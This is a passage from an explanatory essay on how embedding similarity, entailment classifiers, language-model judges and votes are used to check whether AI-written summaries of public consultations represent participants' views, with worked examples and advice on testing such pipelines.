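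Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly exclude people who criticise or distrust AI. The top row for each topic fits this conclusion, but other rows don't. Only 0.7% of the cluster sceptical of AI in education counts as excluded. The figures for the other trust clusters imply that at most ten of the 415 people (2.4%) in that topic's sceptical cluster count as excluded. But half of the people who wanted trust through transparency and regulation count as excluded, although the official summary begins with the point that trust depends on transparency.

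The method itself also produces part of the large differences between clusters. Each cluster is a region of the embedding space, and coverage measures how close a text is to the nearest of six points in that space. A cluster far from all six points will have a high exclusion rate whatever the people in it think.

### A contradicted view can count as covered

The more serious problem is that a summary sentence can cover a response that it contradicts. Suppose a summary consists of statement 1, "AI should keep what users tell it private." With the invented embeddings used earlier, the scores are:

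| Response | What the summary does with it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should keep what users tell it private." | Repeats it | 1.00 |
| "AI should not keep what users tell it private." | Contradicts it | 0.84 |
| "My conversations must never be passed on." | Supports it in other words | 0.80 |
| "Free rubbish collection is a good idea." | Omits it | 0.08 |

With Mahajan's threshold of 0.42 for the trust topic, only the person who wrote about rubbish would count as excluded. The person who opposes private conversations would count as covered, and would score higher than someone who agrees with the summary. As in the tests on negation, shared topic and wording affect the score more than the difference in stance does.

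The cluster with 0.7% exclusion may contain real cases of this. The official education summary reports that respondents wanted AI education at every level of schooling. A response saying that AI has no place in schools could easily score as similar to that sentence. The summary also mentions worries about job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency", so it may represent other sceptics fairly. Their high similarity scores don't show whether the summary represents them.

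In a separate check, Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to compare the stance of each education sentence with that of the ten responses nearest to it. The model classified one sentence as matching the responses' stance, four as softening or generalising it, and one as reversing it. According to the sentence classified as a reversal, respondents emphasised critical thinking, ethics and interdisciplinary skills "over narrow technical training". Mahajan writes that the participants with the nearest responses wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training, not just to supplement it.

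Some readers would call this softening rather than reversal, but either way the coverage score did not reflect it. The ten responses had an average similarity of 0.517 to the sentence, so their average coverage was at least 0.517, which is slightly above the average for all participants.

The same check was too inconsistent to use on the trust summary because GPT-4o-mini often gave different answers when it repeated the task. Stronger models may do better. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four language models labeled public comments on a US food-assistance rule as supporting or opposing it. The models were right 93–96% of the time, although they sorted the arguments into very different themes.

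Coverage can also overstate how well a summary represents someone, because one matching sentence is enough for a high score. If someone wrote about privacy, jobs and energy use, a single sentence about jobs could give them a high score even if the summary ignored the other two subjects.

### What low coverage can establish

Low coverage is more useful because it can lead a reader to a missing subject. For example, members of the cluster critical of educational technology wrote about the exploitation of data and about companies taking control of the technology. The official education summary mentions neither, so the cluster's low scores point to a real omission.

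The cluster with 88.1% exclusion is a less clear case. Its members doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable. The official trust summary mentions accountability, penalties and "strong skepticism toward generative AI", but presents these mostly as demands for regulation, which is different from doubting that regulation would work. Its writers could still argue that they had summarised the distrust in general terms.

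Mahajan acknowledges that the score can't separate exclusion from fair generalisation. If a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", the similarity drops even though the view is still there. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as necessary for exclusion but not proof of it. The statements about privacy show that it isn't necessary either, because a summary can misrepresent someone whose coverage is high.

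A second measure in the paper, based on key phrases, has similar limits. About 77% of the education summary's key phrases also appeared in participants' texts, but only 13% of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But the summary had 30 key phrases and the participants had 2,272. If each phrase could match only one other, even a perfect summary with 30 key phrases would contain 1.3% of the participants' phrases. The measure also ignores stance, since "privacy" counts as a match whether the writer wants more privacy or less.

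Coverage doesn't show how many people held a view, either. The official report gives no such numbers, so the news site BetaKit counted keywords in the responses. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found terms about AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and terms about its harms in 34.6%. These figures measure how many entries raised each subject, not how many people supported or opposed AI, because someone who called privacy fears exaggerated would probably count under harms.

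### Other embedding models and short answers

The paper's main coverage scores almost certainly come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The methods section names that model, the robustness checks list it as the primary one, and the coverage formula uses embeddings with 3,072 coordinates, as that model produces. An early passage instead describes the main model as a "pre-trained sentence transformer", which would suggest an open model such as all-mpnet-base-v2.

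Mahajan recalculated the scores with all-mpnet-base-v2 and nomic-embed-text. The new rankings of participants had correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 with the original ranking, and the same clusters scored poorly with every model. The models gave the same result on whether a person was excluded in 86–91% of cases, but this rate is high partly because most people are not excluded under any model. If each model classifies 16% of people as excluded, a second model would also exclude only about 57–72% of the people excluded by the first. An official could reasonably use the scores to choose which clusters to read, but telling a particular participant that the summary left them out would be much riskier.

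The ranking of clusters also stayed the same with thresholds between half a standard deviation and two standard deviations below the average, although the exclusion rate for education ranged from 31.8% to 1.6%.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one model or threshold, but all three models could make the same mistake, so the checks don't establish that coverage measures representation. Two of the models, text-embedding-3-large and all-mpnet-base-v2, predicted real votes only weakly in the tests by Blair and colleagues.

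Mahajan also estimates that, after adjusting for other features of the text, being among the shortest fifth of answers lowered coverage by 0.039 for education and 0.037 for trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Assertive language raised it by about 0.024. Mahajan interprets such effects as a disadvantage that AI summaries impose on people who write briefly or unusually. But the score itself could also be the cause, because a short answer gives the embedding model less to match with a long official sentence, even if the sentence expresses the same view.

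Among the people who answered both topics, 154 scored low enough to count as excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Their views may be missing from both summaries, or their writing style may lower their scores whatever the summaries contain. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting the same opinions at different lengths and in different styles and checking how much the coverage changes.

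### Justified representation

An average coverage score also doesn't show whether a large group with a shared view has been left out. Under justified representation, a rule from voting theory, if n people take part and there is room for k items, any group of at least n/k people who agree on something deserves some representation. With 100 people and room for five items, a group of 20 is large enough.

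In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) define the rule using approvals. A group qualifies if it has at least n/k members and they all approve of the same item. The selection represents the group if at least one member approves of at least one selected item. This is a weak requirement, since 19 members of a group of 20 could still dislike everything in the selection. But when the team applied the rule to comments about campus protests on Remesh, more people approved of at least one selected comment.

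Researchers also use "coverage" for that number, which Grossi describes as one way to judge a set of ideas. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instead forms factions from simulated lawmakers' votes, then counts how many of them a statement covers. Both measures are based on what people or simulated people endorse, while Mahajan's is based on what their texts resemble.

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) applies justified representation without any approvals. It studies deliberative polls, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and then put questions to experts. The groups propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer, so a moderator chooses a slate of about 5 to 15.

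Nobody had recorded which questions each participant wanted to hear. The team therefore assumed that a participant's utility, meaning how much a question is worth to them, equals its cosine similarity to the question they had proposed:

uᵢ(q) = cos(qᵢ, q).

The value of a whole slate W to participant i, written vᵢ(W), is their utility for the best question on it. The slate fails if there is a group S of at least n/k participants and a proposed question q such that

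the lowest uᵢ(q) in S > the highest vᵢ(W) in S.

In other words, every member's utility for q is higher than any member's utility for the slate. If c is the size of the largest group with such an objection, the slate's score is

α = c × k / n.

Lower scores are better, and a slate satisfies justified representation if its score is below 1.

The team audited 12 sessions from three deliberations, one on American democracy and two on AI. They compared the moderators' slates with random slates, slates written by GPT-4o, and an optimised selection of participants' own questions.

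| Slate | Average α over the 12 sessions | Sessions with a score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions (average of 100) | 1.25 | 12 |
| Chosen by moderators | 1.10 | 6 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100) | 0.82 | 3 |
| Best of the 100 by GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0 |
| Optimised selection of participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

The worst moderator slate scored 2.23, in a 2023 session on chatbots with 293 proposed questions and 11 places. About 27 proposers would have been enough to deserve a question, and by this measure about 60 shared an objection. (The calculation treats each proposed question as one voter, so people who proposed nothing have no weight.)

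The last two rows are a poor comparison with the moderators' slates because the program chose the slates in those rows by the same score used to evaluate them. The average GPT-4o slate didn't have this advantage but still scored better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. Whether participants would have preferred it depends on whether similarity is a good measure of utility.

### Is similarity a good measure of utility?

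De and colleagues tested their assumption on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. With three embedding models, a random duplicate pair had a higher similarity than a random non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. Slates optimised with one embedding model also scored well with the others.

The Quora test shows that embeddings can be used to identify two versions of the same question, but not to predict which of two different questions a participant would rather hear answered, and most of the audit's comparisons are of the latter kind. De and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their estimates with the participants, and suggest doing so during a live deliberation. Blair and colleagues cite the audit as an example of a method that needs embeddings to reflect preferences. Ariel Procaccia is an author of both papers.

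The assumption is more plausible for questions than for value statements. A supporter and an opponent of ranked-choice voting may both want to know how well it has worked elsewhere, so either may find the other's question useful. But some questions imply a stance. "How will you stop companies passing on our conversations?" and "How will the police get conversations when they need them?" are about the same subject, but an answer to one may not help the person who asked the other much.

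With value statements, a slate could pass the audit while contradicting half of the participants. Suppose 100 people take part and there are two places, so 50 people deserve one:

- 25 wrote "AI should keep what users tell it private."
- 25 wrote "My conversations must never be passed on."
- 50 wrote "Free rubbish collection is a good idea."

A language model then mistakenly produces a slate with the rubbish statement and "AI should not keep what users tell it private." In the invented embeddings, the first 25 people have a utility of 0.84 for this slate, because the false privacy statement repeats most of their words. The second 25 have a utility of 0.35.

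If someone proposes adding "AI should keep what users tell it private", its utility is 1.00 for the first 25 people and 0.80 for the second 25. All 50 gain, but they don't count as an objecting group under the definition, because 0.80 is lower than the 0.84 that some of them supposedly get already. Proposing "My conversations must never be passed on" fails for the same reason. The largest objecting group has 25 members, so α is 25 × 2/100 = 0.5 and the slate passes comfortably. If the audit used approvals instead of similarities, it would detect the mistake, since all 50 would approve of either privacy statement and none would approve of anything on the slate.

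A stricter version of the rule wouldn't fix this on its own. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) assigns each person to one statement on the slate and requires that at least one member of every qualifying group get a statement they rate highly enough. If those ratings still came from similarity, the false statement would look like a good match for the first 25 people.

Organisers can also ask people directly whether a summary represents them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated how well an AI-written summary represented it. They had not contributed to the summaries they rated, so their ratings don't show whether the original contributors felt represented. But a government that has its participants' contact details could ask a sample of them the same question before publishing the summary.

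## What can replace similarity, and how should a pipeline be tested?

An embedding model processes each statement separately from the one it will be compared with. Entailment classifiers and language-model judges avoid this limitation by processing both statements together, and votes avoid it because people read the statements themselves. These methods are better suited to detecting disagreement, but each comparison takes more computation or human effort, and they also make errors.

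Compute matters because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. A consultation with 5,000 statements has about 12.5 million pairs (5,000 × 4,999 / 2).

| Method | What it reads | Work for 5,000 statements | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Each text alone | 5,000 model runs, then quick arithmetic | Places opposing statements together |
| Entailment classifier | Two texts together | 12.5 million model runs | Misses opposition that isn't a strict contradiction |
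| Language-model judge | Two texts and an instruction | 12.5 million longer model runs | Follows a badly chosen question or scale |
| Position label | A text and a written claim | 5,000 model runs per claim | Has no place for views that the claim doesn't cover |
| Votes | People read the statements | Perhaps 15 votes per person | Leaves most of the vote matrix empty |

At Ghafouri's estimate of 32 milliseconds per pair, 12.5 million pairs would take about 4.6 days. If a language-model judge processes 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per pair, including its instructions and the two statements, the total is 3.75 billion tokens. *SEFORA* (2026), which compares pieces of feedback on student essays, puts several pairs in each request to avoid repeating a long guideline. This reduces the number of tokens per pair but not the number of pairs.

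### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier estimates how likely it is that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Yanitski and Westbury's study, a score based on these probabilities best matched people's questionnaire answers.

The classifier should easily distinguish "AI should keep what users tell it private" from its negation. But it was trained to judge whether two statements are logically compatible, not whether people would endorse both. It may label the privacy statement and "The police need to see what criminals tell chatbots" as neutral, because they don't strictly contradict each other. It may also label the privacy statement and "AI should alert someone when a user plans violence" as a contradiction, although many people would agree with both.

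### Asking a language model whether someone would agree

A language-model judge can use background knowledge that a strict reading of the texts leaves out, but its answer depends on the question and the rating scale. Under the rubric in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models score the similarity of "underlying semantic concepts and ideas" from 0 to 100. A statement and its negation share nearly all their concepts, so a judge could correctly give them a high score under this rubric. For a consultation, it is better to ask whether the person who wrote one statement would endorse the other. As for the scale, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' ratings matched people's best on a scale from 0 to 5.

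*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) uses GPT-4o to read what a person has written and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person would agree with a new statement. A 6 means a perfect match, a 3 means agreement with roughly half of the statement's points, and a 1 means that the statement "contradicts or is irrelevant to" the person's opinion. This is a problem for detecting disagreement, because someone who opposes the statement and someone who wrote about an unrelated topic can both get a 1.

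The model also tended to favour short, generic statements. To correct for this, the researchers had it rate how many of the person's specific details each statement contained, again from 1 to 6, and calculated

utility = agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5.

Someone who fully agrees with a statement that contains none of their details would therefore get a utility of 6 − 1 = 5.

The paper reports a check of the ratings against votes, but none against human ratings on this scale. For each of 51 Polis users from Bowling Green, the researchers drew five statements the user had voted for and five the user had voted against. For 84% of the users, the average rating was higher for the statements they had voted for.

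That figure isn't comparable with triplet accuracy, because averaging five ratings cancels out some of the errors. If the errors are independent and all users are equally predictable, 84% on averages of five corresponds to about 67% on single pairs of statements. The paper's confidence interval, 72.5% to 92.1%, would correspond to 61% to 74%. The untuned sentence-T5-XL scored 57.6% on triplets from the same conversation. The judge was probably better than that, but it was still wrong about many individual preferences. The users in its test were also unusually active voters.

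GPT-4o also judged 84% of users correctly with a second prompt that made it reason step by step. Its verdicts under the two prompts differed for eight users, and each prompt gave the right verdict for four of them. Changing a judge's prompt may therefore change its verdicts on particular people without changing its overall accuracy.

### Labelling a position as well as a theme

If officials have already written a proposal, they can have a model label each response as for or against it. This takes 5,000 judgments, instead of the 12.5 million needed to compare every pair of responses.

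The UK government's Consult tool works this way. *Consult*, a 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a series of language-model prompts. A model first labels whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then generates themes from batches of responses formed using these labels, merges duplicate themes and rewords them neutrally. Finally, it assigns the themes to responses. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for instance, "freedom of choice" could be a theme, with each response's position recorded separately.

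The developers had tried BERTopic, a popular tool that clusters embeddings. Users found its topics hard to understand and hard to influence, and assigning several topics to one response was difficult.

In a test on three consultation questions, with 200 responses each, the model's position labels matched those of a senior policy adviser about 85% of the time, which DSIT describes as comparable to the two human labellers. On themes, the model matched the adviser 62% of the time and the humans did so 70–73% of the time, though this measure gave no credit for partial matches. The model took 3 minutes and the humans took 6 hours.

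Later evaluations are larger but cover only themes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left the model's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F score was 0.76. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and the model used it 47 times, partly because some reviewers needed somewhere to put negative responses. Neutral themes don't show whether a response is negative, so anyone who counts or checks them should also see the position label.

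Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), on a consultation about disability benefits, reports an F score of 0.816 between the tool and a reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers. The reviewers started from the tool's labels and changed those they thought were wrong. This favours the tool, because a reviewer's labels differ from the tool's only by that reviewer's edits, while two reviewers' labels can differ by the edits of both. A fair comparison would have reviewers label the responses without seeing the tool's output.

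Even so, a government notice from July 2026, *Consult* (2026), announces a waiting list for the tool and a planned rollout across government in 2027.

### What an 85% accurate label does to a count

The models that Najera and colleagues tested labeled stance correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Consult. But even random errors distort the totals. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people support a proposal and a model mislabels 15% of each side. It would count 765 actual supporters and 15 opponents as supporters, for a total of 780, so the opposition would appear to be 22% instead of 10%.

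Errors can also favour one side. If 500 people support the proposal and 500 oppose it, a model that mislabels 10% of supporters and 20% of opponents is 85% accurate but reports 550 supporters and 450 opponents. Officials can't tell from Consult's published figure whether its errors favour one side, so they need the error rate for each side.

The label's definition can add another bias. The documentation for Consult's open-source package, *Welcome to ThemeFinder*, describes the first step as analysing both "emotional tone and position". Tone and position often differ. For example, someone can angrily support a proposal because the government has taken too long to act.

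Models that rate on a scale may also use too little of it. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) reports a test in which language models rated 345 generated survey answers. The variance of their errors was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for a method that used embeddings, and their errors leaned in one direction. Vera Pichardo interprets the low variance as compression. It could also mean that the language models made smaller errors, so the consistent lean is more worrying than the low variance.

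### The strongest case for embeddings

The embedding method in that experiment is semantic similarity rating, which turns a written verdict into a number. It compares the verdict with five fixed reference sentences, running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If s₁ to s₅ are the cosine similarities and s_min is the lowest of them, the weight of point k on the scale is

pₖ = (sₖ − s_min) / [ (s₁ − s_min) + … + (s₅ − s_min) ],

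and the rating is

r = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

Suppose a verdict has similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.70 to the five sentences. Subtracting 0.60 leaves weights of 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.10, which give a rating of 4.0. Without the subtraction, the weights would be nearly equal and the rating would be 3.1, close to the middle of the scale.

Fixed reference sentences make the task easier than comparing two opinions. For embeddings of length 1, a verdict v is closer to the top reference a₅ than to the bottom one a₁ by

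cos(v, a₅) − cos(v, a₁) = v · (a₅ − a₁).

The two references share a subject and most of their words, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common. This leaves roughly a direction from disagreement to agreement, which is the same for every verdict. Two free opinions can also differ in subject, tone, length and reasons, all of which affect their cosine. The writer of a verdict has also already done the hard part by reading a proposal and deciding what they think of it.

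*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. Language models played consumers and wrote short answers, which the method converted into ratings. The researchers compared the distribution of these ratings with the real one in each survey, using a score that is 1 when the two are identical. With GPT-4o, the average score was 0.88. It was 0.72 when a language model converted the same kind of answers into ratings, and 0.26 when the simulated consumers gave a number directly, since they mostly chose 3.

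This is good evidence that the method produces a realistic spread of ratings, but not that it rates individual texts correctly. The real consumers had supplied numbers, so the researchers never compared anyone's written answer with that person's own rating. They also tuned the reference sentences by hand on the same 57 surveys. A method can also match the overall distribution with little information about which products people prefer. When the researchers removed the demographic details from one model's instructions, the distributions matched even better (0.91), but the correlation for its product ranking fell from 92% to 50% of the best achievable.

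Vera Pichardo tested the method on single answers, using 69 cases. It gave exactly the expected rating 65–67% of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another. When Claude and GPT-4o rated the answers directly, Claude was right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. Reference sentences in everyday language did 29 percentage points better than formal survey phrases.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2026 dissertation, applied the method to bridging statements, which try to express common ground within a party. Simulated Swiss lawmakers, built from parliamentary records, each wrote a short verdict on a draft statement. The references ranged from "It's very unlikely that I would agree with this" to "It's very likely that I would agree with this". A faction counted as covered if its members' average rating was at least 3.75. The drafts often covered more factions than the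 parties' own press releases did, mainly for left and centre parties.

No real lawmaker rated the drafts. A language model had also revised them using the simulated lawmakers' feedback, which gave them an advantage over the press releases. The top and bottom references differ by a single prefix, and embeddings often represent that kind of difference weakly. Maier and colleagues noticed the same problem with their own references. Subtracting the lowest similarity spreads the ratings out, but it also magnifies errors.

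In a consultation, semantic similarity rating could suit answers like "I'd accept this if there were an appeal process" to one clear proposal. It can't determine whether two residents agree if they wrote about different things.

### Sort by topic, then settle the stance

The usual compromise is to use embeddings to sort the statements by topic, which they do well, and then use a judge or votes to determine who agrees within each topic. If 5,000 statements fall into 50 topics of 100, there are 50 × 4,950 = 247,500 pairs within topics, about 2% of all possible pairs. If someone writes two or three claims for each topic, a judge can label each statement against its topic's claims with only 10,000 to 15,000 labels.

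Real topics are less even in size. A single topic with 2,000 statements would contain about 2 million pairs, so large topics need written claims or a further split. The first step can also make errors that the second can't correct. If "My conversations must never be passed on" is sorted under telephone companies, no judge will compare it with the statements about AI. Allowing a statement to belong to several topics reduces this risk.

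Boehmer and colleagues use a version of this design. Embeddings find people whose texts are close, GPT-4o writes a statement for them, and the agreement ratings determine who supports it. The researchers separated the steps because GPT-4o struggled to find coherent groups by itself. Grouping someone with people they disagree with has a limited effect here, since a person with a low rating doesn't count as a supporter. But if the embeddings never group the supporters of a view together, GPT-4o may not write a statement for them.

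They also built a second kind of embedding, which measures agreement more directly. A language model rated each person's likely agreement with 50 statements, and these ratings became the person's coordinates. The scale had seven points with "neutral / unknown" in the middle, so opposition and irrelevance received different ratings. For 5,000 people, this would take 250,000 ratings.

A pipeline can also check positions before it compares embeddings. To build its simulated lawmakers, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* compared the embeddings of two policy descriptions only if the lawmaker had taken the same position on both and both affected the same groups of people. It then merged the descriptions that were similar. If the position labels are right, this rule prevents a statement from being merged with its opposite, however similar their wording.

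### Testing with reversed and reworded statements

Published scores come from other topics, languages and kinds of writing, so anyone running a pipeline should test it on statements from their own consultation. A basic test takes a few days:

1. Draw 200 real statements at random, no more than one per person.
2. For each, write a version that reverses the position in nearly the same words and another that keeps the position in different words.
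3. Have two people, who don't know which version is which, judge whether the original writer would endorse each one. Discard the cases they can't agree on.
4. Count how often the pipeline places the version that agrees closer to the original.

A language model can write the versions, but people should check them, because a rewrite may change more than the wording. Another useful version agrees with the original in nearly the same words. If the pipeline ranks that version correctly but fails on the one that agrees in very different words, it can detect the reversal but gives too much weight to vocabulary. A fourth version could add an exception, such as "unless someone's life is in danger", to test whether the pipeline treats it as a duplicate of the original.

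With n triplets and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 200 triplets and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.069, or about ±7 percentage points. A score of 55% would be compatible with guessing, while 60% would be fairly good evidence of some ability. Halving the margin takes 800 triplets. Triplets from the same person are not independent, so adding them would reduce the margin by less.

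If the pipeline merges everything above a similarity threshold, the share of reversed versions above that threshold matters more than the ranking. The same triplets can test a language-model judge. That test should also present each pair in both orders, since the judge's answer may depend on which text comes first.

### Votes, clusters and participants

Constructed opposites don't show what people would choose, so the next test needs votes. Organisers could ask 100 respondents to vote on 15 statements each and check whether the pipeline ranks the statements each respondent approved of above those they rejected. Organisers must not use these votes to build any part of the pipeline, including any projection learned from votes. Each respondent should count equally, and the pipeline should beat ranking statements by popularity.

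To test the clusters, reviewers can draw 30 random statements from each and label them for or against a claim that matches the cluster's title. If 10% of a large cluster opposes the claim, a sample of 30 will miss the opponents about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A sample of five would miss them 59% of the time, so reviewers should not rely on a title that a language model wrote after reading a handful of statements. Reviewers should also compare the share of statements for and against the claim in each cluster with the share in the whole topic. If the topic and every cluster in it are split 60–40, the clusters provide no information about who agrees with whom.

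If a model supplies the labels, a person should label a sample without seeing them. *In your own words* (2026), a study of themes in survey answers, did this with 100 responses for each of 24 themes. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and checked whether the model applied each theme more or less often than the person did. Kappa matters when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of responses support a proposal, a model that labels every response as supportive is right 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

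Finally, organisers can show participants the statements that the software merged with theirs, along with the group's title, and ask whether they would accept these as their own view and what is missing. Some people will accept almost anything that sounds reasonable, so organisers should include a few deliberately wrong merges that pair a person's statement with one that opposes it. If participants accept 90% of the real merges and 85% of the false ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the real merges were right.
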